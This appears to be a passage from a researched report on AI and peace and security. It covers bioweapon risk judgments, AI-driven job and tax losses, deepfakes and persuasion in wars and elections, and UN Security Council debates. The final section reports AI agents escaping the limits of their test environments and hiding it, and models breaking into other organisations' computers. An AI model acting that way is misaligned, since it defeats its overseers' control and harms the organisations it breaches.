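Developers have since made more worrying judgments. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The warning doesn't contradict the trial, which tested beginners with older models. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check its judgment because it rests partly on tests too sensitive to publish. The trial is better evidence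 of what novices could do in 2025, while the warning is more relevant to a state programme or a trained group today.

Even a suspected biological attack could set states against each other, because they can't tell from an outbreak alone who started it, or whether anyone did. Relations between Australia and China worsened in 2020 although neither government had accused the other of a deliberate attack. In April Australia called for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. The next month China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing, and relations took years to recover.

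## Could economic shocks from AI unsettle states?

The Philippines might be among the first countries to suffer if AI severely damaged national economies. Its outsourcing industry answers calls, processes bills and handles bookings for foreign companies, and language models can already do some of this work. In 2024 the industry employed about 1.8 million people and earned about $38 billion, roughly 8 per cent of the country's output.

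The loss of those jobs would endanger peace only if four things happened in turn. First, foreign companies would have to replace Filipino workers with AI. The country's incomes and tax revenue would then have to fall, or flow to a few people. Next, Filipinos would have to turn against their government, or the government become too weak to govern. Finally, that discontent or weakness would have to lead to fighting, inside the country or with another state.

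If each of the four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, only one exposed country in sixteen would end up fighting, but that would still mean about six conflicts among a hundred exposed countries. Economists have measured the first step in a few rich countries and have partial evidence on the second. For the last two, they have to extrapolate from older shocks, such as droughts and competition from Chinese factories.

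### Jobs and export industries

The most detailed evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, follow millions of workers up to June 2026 and find no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

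That figure measures a gap between two groups of occupations, not a 19 per cent fall in employment. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, young people's employment has fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the others, leaving a relative gap of about 19 per cent (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Nearly half of the gap therefore reflects growth in the other occupations. Employers have mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

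AI may not be the whole explanation. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that the gap persists when technology firms are excluded and after accounting for interest rates. But it shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. But the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, reports that Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that institutions matter, although the studies also differ in method.

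Companies' announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Financial Express' *IMF warns, AI could hit 40% of jobs worldwide* (2026) reports that American employers blamed AI for 116,175 planned job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22 per cent of all the cuts they announced. Those cuts amount to less than 0.1 per cent of American jobs, and some companies may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

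A recession could end the current calm in the labour market. Gita Gopinath, then a senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made this argument in a 2024 speech reprinted in Eurasia Review's *Crisis Amplifier*. She said that profitable firms can buy new technology and still keep the workers it could replace, but that they let those workers go in a downturn. She cited research showing that nearly 90 per cent of automation-related job losses in the United States since the mid-1980s came in the first year of a recession. If AI follows the same pattern, payroll records from a boom will understate how many jobs it can replace.

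Much less is known about developing countries. The IMF estimates that 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries (Fitzgerald, 2024, *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says*). These figures include jobs that AI would make more productive, so they are not forecasts of unemployment. In Latin America, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that exposure is concentrated among educated city dwellers in formal jobs, while informal workers such as street vendors are less exposed.

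Poorer countries face greater danger where one industry exposed to AI earns much of their foreign income. Employment among young Americans has fallen in some occupations, including customer service, but when an American bank automates calls that it used to send to Manila, the lost jobs do not appear in American payroll records. The Philippine customer service industry was still adding jobs in 2024, so its collapse is only a forecast. It could happen quickly, however, because a few large foreign clients can each end thousands of jobs by not renewing a contract.

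### Incomes and taxes

Even if displaced workers find new jobs, they may earn less. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, thinks AI creates more jobs than it eliminates, but expects many of the new ones to be in poorly paid services. In The Irish Times' *IMF chief alarmed at ‘slow-moving tsunami’ of AI for jobs, taxes* (2026), she also warns that AI could shift income from labour, which governments traditionally tax most, to capital.

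A country that buys its AI abroad can lose tax revenue when AI replaces workers. Suppose an insurer pays its clerks 100 a year, of which the state takes 20 in income tax. The insurer then replaces the clerks with an AI service, for which it pays a foreign company 80. Its profit rises by 20, and at a corporate tax rate of 30 per cent the state collects 6. Unless the clerks find other taxable work, the state has lost 14. Because the other 80 has gone abroad, even taxing all of the extra profit would only bring revenue back to 20, and it would leave the insurer no reason to use AI.

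IMF economists Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in their note *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Rio Times' *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (2026), they warn that higher corporate taxes may only partly replace lost income tax, especially in countries that use AI services without producing them. The poorest states are less vulnerable to this loss because most of their workers work informally and pay no income tax.

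The loss of revenue is so far a projection, and projections vary too widely for a finance minister to plan for the whole range. The Scientific Panel cites conservative estimates in which AI raises productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. It also describes a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while labour's share of income drops from around 60 per cent towards zero.

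There is better evidence that the gains from building AI are concentrated. In October 2026 the IMF calculated that 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of global growth, compared with 54 in April, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). Suppliers of AI hardware such as South Korea and Malaysia had done well. But AI explains only part of the change, because the war in the Middle East had pushed several Gulf states into deep recession and raised energy costs for importers.

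### Dependence on foreign computing power

The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent and all other countries together have 10 per cent, according to the Scientific Panel. Chip production is even more concentrated. Three companies each hold at least 80 per cent of the world market for one essential step: the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC for the manufacture of leading chips, and America's Nvidia for the design of AI chips. These companies can charge high prices, and their governments can try to control who buys from them.

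The harm to a state cut off by its AI supplier would depend on how it uses AI. If its tax office runs a foreign model through the cloud, the service stops as soon as the supplier closes the account. The office would slow down if it had kept its experienced staff, but might be unable to collect taxes at all if it had let them go. A state that runs a downloadable model on its own computers is safer, because the developer can't switch the model off. The state would still need new chips to replace broken ones or run larger models, and its defences against hackers would fall behind as attackers got better models.

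In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara that India had not. Nayara lost access to its email and its own data, went to court in Delhi, and had its service back about a week later. A ministry that depended on a foreign supplier for benefit payments could lose access in the same way, and far more people would be affected.

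The Scientific Panel refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". A supplier's government could win a vote at the UN or a mining concession just by threatening to cut a customer off. But other customers would see the threat and look for alternatives, including Chinese models they can download.

Most states that depend on foreign AI couldn't attack a supplier that cut them off, whereas Japan, under the oil embargo of 1941, had a navy that could seize oil fields. Dependent states are more likely to accept worse terms or move closer to the other AI power. Though far short of war, either response would reduce their independence and could harden the division between American and Chinese blocs.

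### From hardship to violence

Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compares AI with free trade, which made countries richer overall, though many factory workers lost their livelihoods. He says that without help for the people who lose out, "you get a backlash" (Associated Press, *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI*, 2026).

Research on trade supports him. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), David Autor and colleagues found that American districts exposed to Chinese imports moved to the right and elected more conservative Republicans, although they called the evidence strong but not definitive. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018) that regions of western Europe hit harder by Chinese competition gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties. With Massimo Anelli,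 they later found a similar effect among people whose jobs were vulnerable to industrial robots.

All this research is about votes in established democracies. Elections give angry people a way to remove a government without fighting, and a nationalist government can raise tariffs or leave treaties without going to war. The voting studies do not address whether many such governments would make war more likely.

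Research on civil war is more directly relevant, but its results conflict. War also causes poverty, so a correlation between the two does not show that poverty causes war. To address this problem, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used changes in rainfall, which war does not affect, to isolate changes in economic growth in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), they found that a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by about half.

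By this measure, the loss of the Philippines' entire outsourcing industry could be dangerous if it happened within a year or so. Spread over a decade, it would reduce annual growth by less than one percentage point. The African result is also contested. Antonio Ciccone found in 2011 that conflict was unrelated to rainfall in more recent data. Miguel and Satyanath replied that rainfall had by then become a poor predictor of African growth.

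Losing an outsourcing industry would be more like a fall in export prices than a drought, because both start with foreign buyers. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, examined export prices across the developing world over half a century. They found that price shocks did not start new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries were already at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly, but this effect was weak.

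One reason for the null result may be that price rises have opposite effects for different exports. In Colombia, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that violence rose in coffee-growing areas when the price of coffee fell, because wages also fell, making it relatively more attractive to join an armed group. In oil-producing areas, violence rose when the price of oil rose, because there was more money to fight over. Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin (2021) combined 46 studies in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* and found no effect on average, but less conflict when the prices of labour-intensive crops rose and more when the price of oil did.

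AI could produce both problems at once if it lowered wages and sent large profits to whoever controlled the technology. But unlike Colombian coffee pickers, the people it threatens most are mainly young, educated and urban, and such people are more likely to protest than to join a rebel army. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor (2012) linked the Arab uprisings of 2011 to growing numbers of educated people with poor job prospects. Most of those uprisings began as protests, and whether they turned into wars depended heavily on how the army and foreign powers responded, as the different outcomes in Tunisia and Syria show.

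The path from hardship to war between states is the most speculative. A government in trouble might start a foreign quarrel to rally its people, as Argentina's military rulers are often said to have done when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, during a recession. Cross-country studies of this behaviour have had mixed results. No study has yet traced any conflict, internal or international, to economic losses from AI.

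### A fall in AI investment

States could also suffer if AI falls short of expectations. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and *AI and the global economy* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, describes the boom as increasingly financed by debt. The companies that run the largest data centres now issue 10 per cent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

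The IMF is also worried about circular deals, in which a large technology company invests in an AI developer that promises to buy the investor's chips or computing services. Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*, a Swedish summary of the IMF's October 2026 stability report, counts 14 such deals since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity, alongside $650 billion of debt, and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a developer failed, its investor would lose a shareholding and a major customer at once.

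In the IMF's scenario, a sharp drop in AI investment leaves global output 1.1 per cent lower by 2028 and American output 1.8 per cent lower. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) quotes officials who think even this would probably not cause a global recession. The effects would differ widely between countries, however. Countries that export AI hardware would lose orders, and heavily indebted governments could find it harder to borrow because investors had become more nervous generally. Gopinath's argument applies here too, since a slump caused by disappointment with AI could still lead employers to cut costs by using the AI they already had.

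Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016), in *Going to Extremes*, studied elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 per cent on average after a financial crisis, with no similar shift after normal recessions. Sri Lanka in 2022 is probably a better guide for a poorer country. It ran short of foreign currency and defaulted on its debt, and protesters occupied the president's residence and forced him to flee the country. Parliament then chose a successor, and there was no civil war.

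### How AI growth could reduce conflict

Civil wars are much more common in poor countries than in rich ones. Georgieva estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, which would make the world economy about 5 per cent larger than otherwise. The Daily Upside's *IMF Warns of AI ‘Tsunami’ That Will Wash Away Jobs, Tax Revenue* reports an IMF estimate of 0.2 to 0.8 per cent for emerging Asian economies. If that growth reached ordinary workers, it would make fighting a less attractive way to earn a living. It would also give governments more money for schools and police.

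AI can also soften the kinds of economic shock studied in research on conflict. The Scientific Panel describes systems that combine weather data, satellite images and crop conditions to predict food shortages, so that aid agencies can send cash before families sell their animals or skip meals. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that such early action improves diets. If droughts do cause wars by making farmers desperate, these forecasts may be the cheapest contribution AI could make to peace, and they do not require a frontier model.

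The Colombian evidence suggests that the benefit depends on who receives the money. AI that helps a million smallholders grow more maize should act like a higher coffee price, while AI that mainly enriches a ruling family could act like oil. Data centres are harder to loot than oil wells, because a militia that captured a data centre would still need electricity, engineers and spare parts from abroad, and suppliers could refuse to deal with it.

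## Has AI-made disinformation changed conflicts or elections?

In May 2017 hackers broke into Qatar's state news agency and published invented remarks by the emir that were sympathetic to Iran. Qatar disowned the remarks within hours, but Saudi and Emirati broadcasters kept reporting them. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar. The hackers used a few paragraphs of text and no AI. The four governments had quarrelled with Qatar for years, so they may have used the remarks as a pretext without believing them.

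AI makes disinformation (falsehoods spread to deceive) cheaper to produce and more lifelike, which could affect war or peace in three ways. A fabricated recording, or deepfake, could deceive leaders or the public in a crisis. Chatbots could persuade many people to support a war or a candidate. People could also dismiss real evidence as fake, which would benefit wrongdoers. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

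### Fabrications in a crisis

A fake can start or widen a war only if it reaches someone who can order an attack, or a public angry enough to demand one. They must still believe it when they act, and it must change what they do.

Leaders sometimes fall for fakes. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear destruction, and he reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false, and the dispute went no further. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a brief fall in American share prices, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Official denials stopped both falsehoods, but a government with only minutes to respond to a reported attack might not wait for one.

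On 2 March 2022, a week into the Russian invasion, Ukraine warned that a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky announcing surrender might appear, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). One appeared two weeks later. Hackers also ran its message along the bottom of the screen on the television channel Ukraine 24, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly answered it with a video of his own. No evidence has emerged that any Ukrainian unit stopped fighting.

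John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, told Fortune (2022) that the fake surrender video failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply quickly. Better software solves only the first problem for those making fakes. But a president who is dead, in hiding or cut off from the internet can't reply, so a fake surrender would probably be most dangerous in the first hours of a coup or an invasion.

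Better software was available by 7 May 2025, when India attacked Pakistan, which it blamed for an earlier terrorist attack. That night a video spread in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit losing two fighter jets. The video combined footage of a press conference he had given the previous December with an AI-generated voice. Several news outlets reported the admission and later deleted their stories, according to Mahalanobish's *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video* (2025).

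The fake got past professional editors, but the fighting ended three days later, and nothing public suggests that either government acted on the video. Its likely effect is also hard to guess. It might have made Indians readier to stop by convincing them they were winning, but Pakistan's generals might have felt they had to prove it wrong.

A deepfake video from after the ceasefire was more clearly dangerous. It showed President Trump, who had announced the truce, saying that India had broken it with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) reports that the clip had more than 344,000 views on Facebook. People on both sides also spread plenty of ordinary falsehoods. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes an Indian account that told its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true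 or false".

Fakes reached far more people in the Middle East. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the three most viewed fake videos in BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* had more than 100 million views between them. AI-generated pictures of wrecked F-35 fighters supported a claim that Iran had shot down several Israeli F-35s. Iranian officials repeated the claim for weeks, and state television withdrew it only on 10 July, according to Factnameh's *The First AI War*. Iran stopped fighting on 24 June, while the claim was still circulating, so its commanders presumably knew it was false. A government that believed such a claim might fight on too long.

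In the war that began on 28 February 2026, BBC Verify found AI-generated clips and satellite images with hundreds of millions of views. Many of the people posting them seem to have done so for money. X's head of product said 99 per cent of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to earn the payments X makes for popular posts.

The satellite images are more worrying than the clips, because analysts and officials rely on such pictures. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted one that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar but was a doctored view of the US naval base in Bahrain. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* points out that Iranian attacks had hit bases in both countries, so readers who believed the fake were still right that the attacks had happened. The American government could check the image with its own satellites,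 but a small state that buys its images from commercial suppliers would find that harder.

UN peacekeepers are also vulnerable to disinformation, because they depend on the trust of local people who may have no way to check a rumour. In July 2022 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council about a forged letter in Mali, which alleged that peacekeepers were collaborating with armed groups. The letter spread on WhatsApp, national media reported it, and hostility to the mission grew. There is little public evidence that AI has since made such campaigns worse. In September 2025 Guterres warned the Security Council about deepfakes aimed at peace processes and humanitarian access.

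### Real evidence dismissed as fake

On the first day of the 2026 war, American strikes hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted an authentic photograph of the graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the burden of proof had fallen on the victims. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS says the accusers relied on impressions, such as that the lighting in an image was too good. Their suspicion had some basis, because people were also circulating fake pictures of the victims. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) exposed a fake that showed wrapped bodies.

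Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had similar trouble proving that he was alive. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that nearly five million people saw a post suggesting that he had six fingers in a video and must therefore be an AI double. The video was real. A longer version of the report in the Oman Observer adds that a detection tool rated another real video of him "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools disagreed. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that his own account had also posted a clip in which AI made him appear to speak Farsi, which probably added to the doubt.

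The liar's dividend affects war or peace only if someone rejects real evidence that would otherwise have changed what they did. For example, a government whose troops broke a ceasefire might call the footage fake and keep allies who would otherwise have abandoned it. In a war-crimes case, a commander's claim that someone cloned his voice can have procedural value even if the judges eventually reject it, as *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) explains. Nothing suggests that doubts about Minab altered the course of the war. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes slow his investigators down but don't fundamentally change how they work.

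*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability, as far as a viewer can tell, that a genuine recording is fake. Suppose 1,000 recordings of alleged atrocities are circulating, 950 real and 50 fake, and nobody can tell them apart by eye. A denial of any one has a 5 per cent chance of being true. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the real recordings carry a digital signature from the camera, which forgers can't copy, so nobody can credibly deny them. Of the 145 recordings without a signature, 50 are fake, so a denial of one of these has a 34 per cent chance of being true. Signatures would therefore protect the evidence of people whose phones provide them but weaken everyone else's, probably including that of many civilians in poor countries. Alimardani says most phones don't yet sign pictures.

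In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested false denials of real political scandals on more than 15,000 American adults. Calling a true story fake helped politicians keep support when the report was in writing, but was largely ineffective against video. The experiments took place before lifelike AI video was common, so such denials may now work better against video. *Deepfakes in warfare*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who studied reactions to deepfakes in the Ukraine war, reports that some people were losing faith in all footage of the war.

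Warnings about AI are a weak remedy for disinformation. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a warning made people trust AI-generated information less in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article. Correcting the article afterwards worked better. If warnings also make people suspicious of authentic footage, they could do more harm than good.

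### Persuasion at scale

A chatbot can change someone's mind without faking anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked to chatbots or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

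The chatbots moved people about 13 points towards the position they were defending, compared with that group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and ordinary people 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The chatbots' advantage seems to have come from the volume of information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on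 AI cites related research in which 15 to 40 per cent of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

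To influence a decision about war or peace, a campaign would have to get enough people into such conversations, and the decision would have to come before the effect wore off. The researchers paid their participants, but real voters can close the window, hear the opposite case an hour later or never start the conversation. If a campaign persuaded one voter in fifty to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, a 13-point shift among those voters would move the whole electorate by 0.26 points, and a 1.9-point shift would move it by about 0.04. A rival campaign with a similar chatbot could cancel out much of that.

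Small effects can still matter in a close vote. In 2016 Colombians rejected a peace agreement with the FARC rebels by less than half a percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues think repeated conversations might sustain the effect, though nobody has tested this. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so the companies that run them may have more opportunity to influence opinion than any campaign that has to find its own audience.

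### Evidence from elections

Online manipulation had its most dramatic political consequence in Romania, but AI-made falsehoods played little visible part. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The government then released intelligence reports that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that used paid influencers and thousands of accounts. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. Nicușor Dan, a supporter of the EU and NATO, won the repeat election in May 2025.

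Secret funding and paid influencers are ordinary manipulation. The court reasonably mentioned AI, since TikTok's recommendation system uses machine learning, but that system selects videos rather than making them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, test accounts reportedly saw several times more content for one candidate than for a rival, although TikTok disputes this. Nobody has shown that deepfakes or AI-written posts gave Georgescu his lead, or measured how many votes the whole campaign changed.

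The Panel also cites a count of 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, found that half of the cases were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but it fits the other evidence.

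Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-made misinformation were overblown. More falsehoods do not necessarily lead more people to believe them, because people's attention is limited. Producers may not want better quality, since a polished video can look less authentic than a shaky one. According to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, AI that writes a personalised message does little to improve the systems for delivering it to the right person, who will probably ignore it anyway. Jewish News reports in *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* that even in the 2026 war, much of the false material was old footage with a new caption.

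This argument has held up well for posts and videos in elections. It is weaker for chatbots, which can answer a voter's objections at length, and for wars, when people urgently want news and have fewer ways to check it. In 2026, for example, commercial satellite companies restricted their images of the Middle East, which delayed journalists trying to verify attacks.

Users can also be slow to catch AI-generated material. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) analysed more than 150,000 notes that X users wrote about misleading images and videos. It found that users initially took longer to report AI-generated ones, though they agreed more readily once someone had identified them. A day's delay may do little harm in a months-long election campaign, but it could matter more in a conflict as short as the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan.

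## What has the Security Council done about AI?

The Security Council has held four formal debates on AI since July 2023, and none of them led to a decision. Public records show no Council resolution devoted to AI and no presidential statement on it. The Council's president reads out such statements on behalf of all 15 members, who must all agree to the text.

Holding a debate is much easier than agreeing on a text. The Council's presidency passes to a different member each month, and presidents normally use it to hold an event on a subject they care about. No permanent member can veto the subject, because votes on what to discuss are procedural. Each of the four AI debates was organised by the United States or one of its allies.

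| Date | Presidency | Briefers | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | António Guterres; Jack Clark (Anthropic); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Governments must not use AI to censor or repress people |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; Yann LeCun (Meta and New York University); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | In favour of shared, non-binding principles for safe AI |
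| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal); Yejin Choi (Stanford) | Against any central control by international bodies |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | Countries should share best practices, without global regulation |

### The first two debates

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the July 2023 debate. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and welcomed the idea of a new UN body for AI. Zeng suggested that the Council set up its own working group on AI, which it could do by itself but has not done.

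Two objections raised that day have come up repeatedly since. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should discuss AI at all, and said experts in specialised forums might need several years to work through the subject. Brazil, then an elected member, warned against treating AI mainly as a security problem and preferred to discuss it in the more inclusive General Assembly.

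Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, chaired the second debate. Global Issues' *Humanity’s fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024) reports that Guterres told ministers every delay in setting international limits increased the danger. The United States could still present itself as a leader on AI, because that March its diplomats had persuaded the General Assembly to adopt its first resolution on the subject without a vote. The resolution encouraged safe AI but was not binding, so it required nothing of American companies. Donald Trump returned to office a month after the debate.

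### The American reversal

Lee Jae Myung, South Korea's president, chaired the 2025 debate, which continued on 25 and 26 September, according to the *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council's work. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the questions South Korea circulated in advance, including one about which misuses of AI were the most immediate and how the Council could address them with its existing tools and mandates.

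Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, spoke for less than five minutes, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. He said the United States would not accept "centralized control" of AI by international bodies, according to the United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he thought were holding up progress. At the same debate, David Lammy, speaking for Britain, said that superintelligence was on the horizon (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). Britain and the United States had been closely aligned on AI in 2023, but two years later they disagreed about whether its gravest risks were real.

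Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to make it reliably follow instructions. According to a UN transcript of the meeting, he added that states which distrust each other would need technical ways to check compliance with any agreement, as they had for nuclear weapons. Choi was concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build all the most advanced models. She asked for research into smaller models that learn from less data, so that more countries could build their own.

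Many elected members shared Choi's concern. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's population but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat". Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism. Panama wanted an international regulatory framework that would guarantee equal access. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, also wanted global rules, to limit the power of a few countries and companies. Newsday reports that he proposed an unusually specific role for the Council, which was to promote safeguards that keep humans in control of military AI and to encourage good practice in peacekeeping.

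Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, described the fighting with India that May as the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. He offered no public proof. He argued more generally that AI makes force easier to use and leaves less time for diplomacy. This was one of the few contributions that dealt directly with whether wars start.

Russia's representative also said that AI would benefit rich countries more than poor ones and could cause social tension and new conflicts. Such inequality would be a reason to send poorer countries money and technology. That is not the Council's job, so the argument fitted Russia's earlier position that the Council should not get involved.

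### The 2026 debate

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, says in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he thought the danger serious enough for the Council to take up, and that it would be naive to think governments had heard of every incident. An unnamed European diplomat says in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* that the key question was whether algorithms reacting to each other could one day start a war. Strategists had written about this scenario, called a flash war, before it reached the Council's agenda.

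The Security Council's high-level meeting on AI risks was the first to concentrate on loss of control over AI, according to Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, told members that some AI agents had got round the limits of their test environments and tried to hide it, and that their actions would have been crimes if people had committed them. He said AI companies admitted that their systems might cause a catastrophe but had offered no convincing technical solution. They kept racing to build stronger systems, he said, which was a choice and not inevitable.

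Amodei made the most concrete requests. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he wanted governments to agree on a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, test models against shared standards, find better ways to check what developers claim, and create an international reporting system for serious incidents. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. Delangue was more upbeat about the breach at Hugging Face, saying "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

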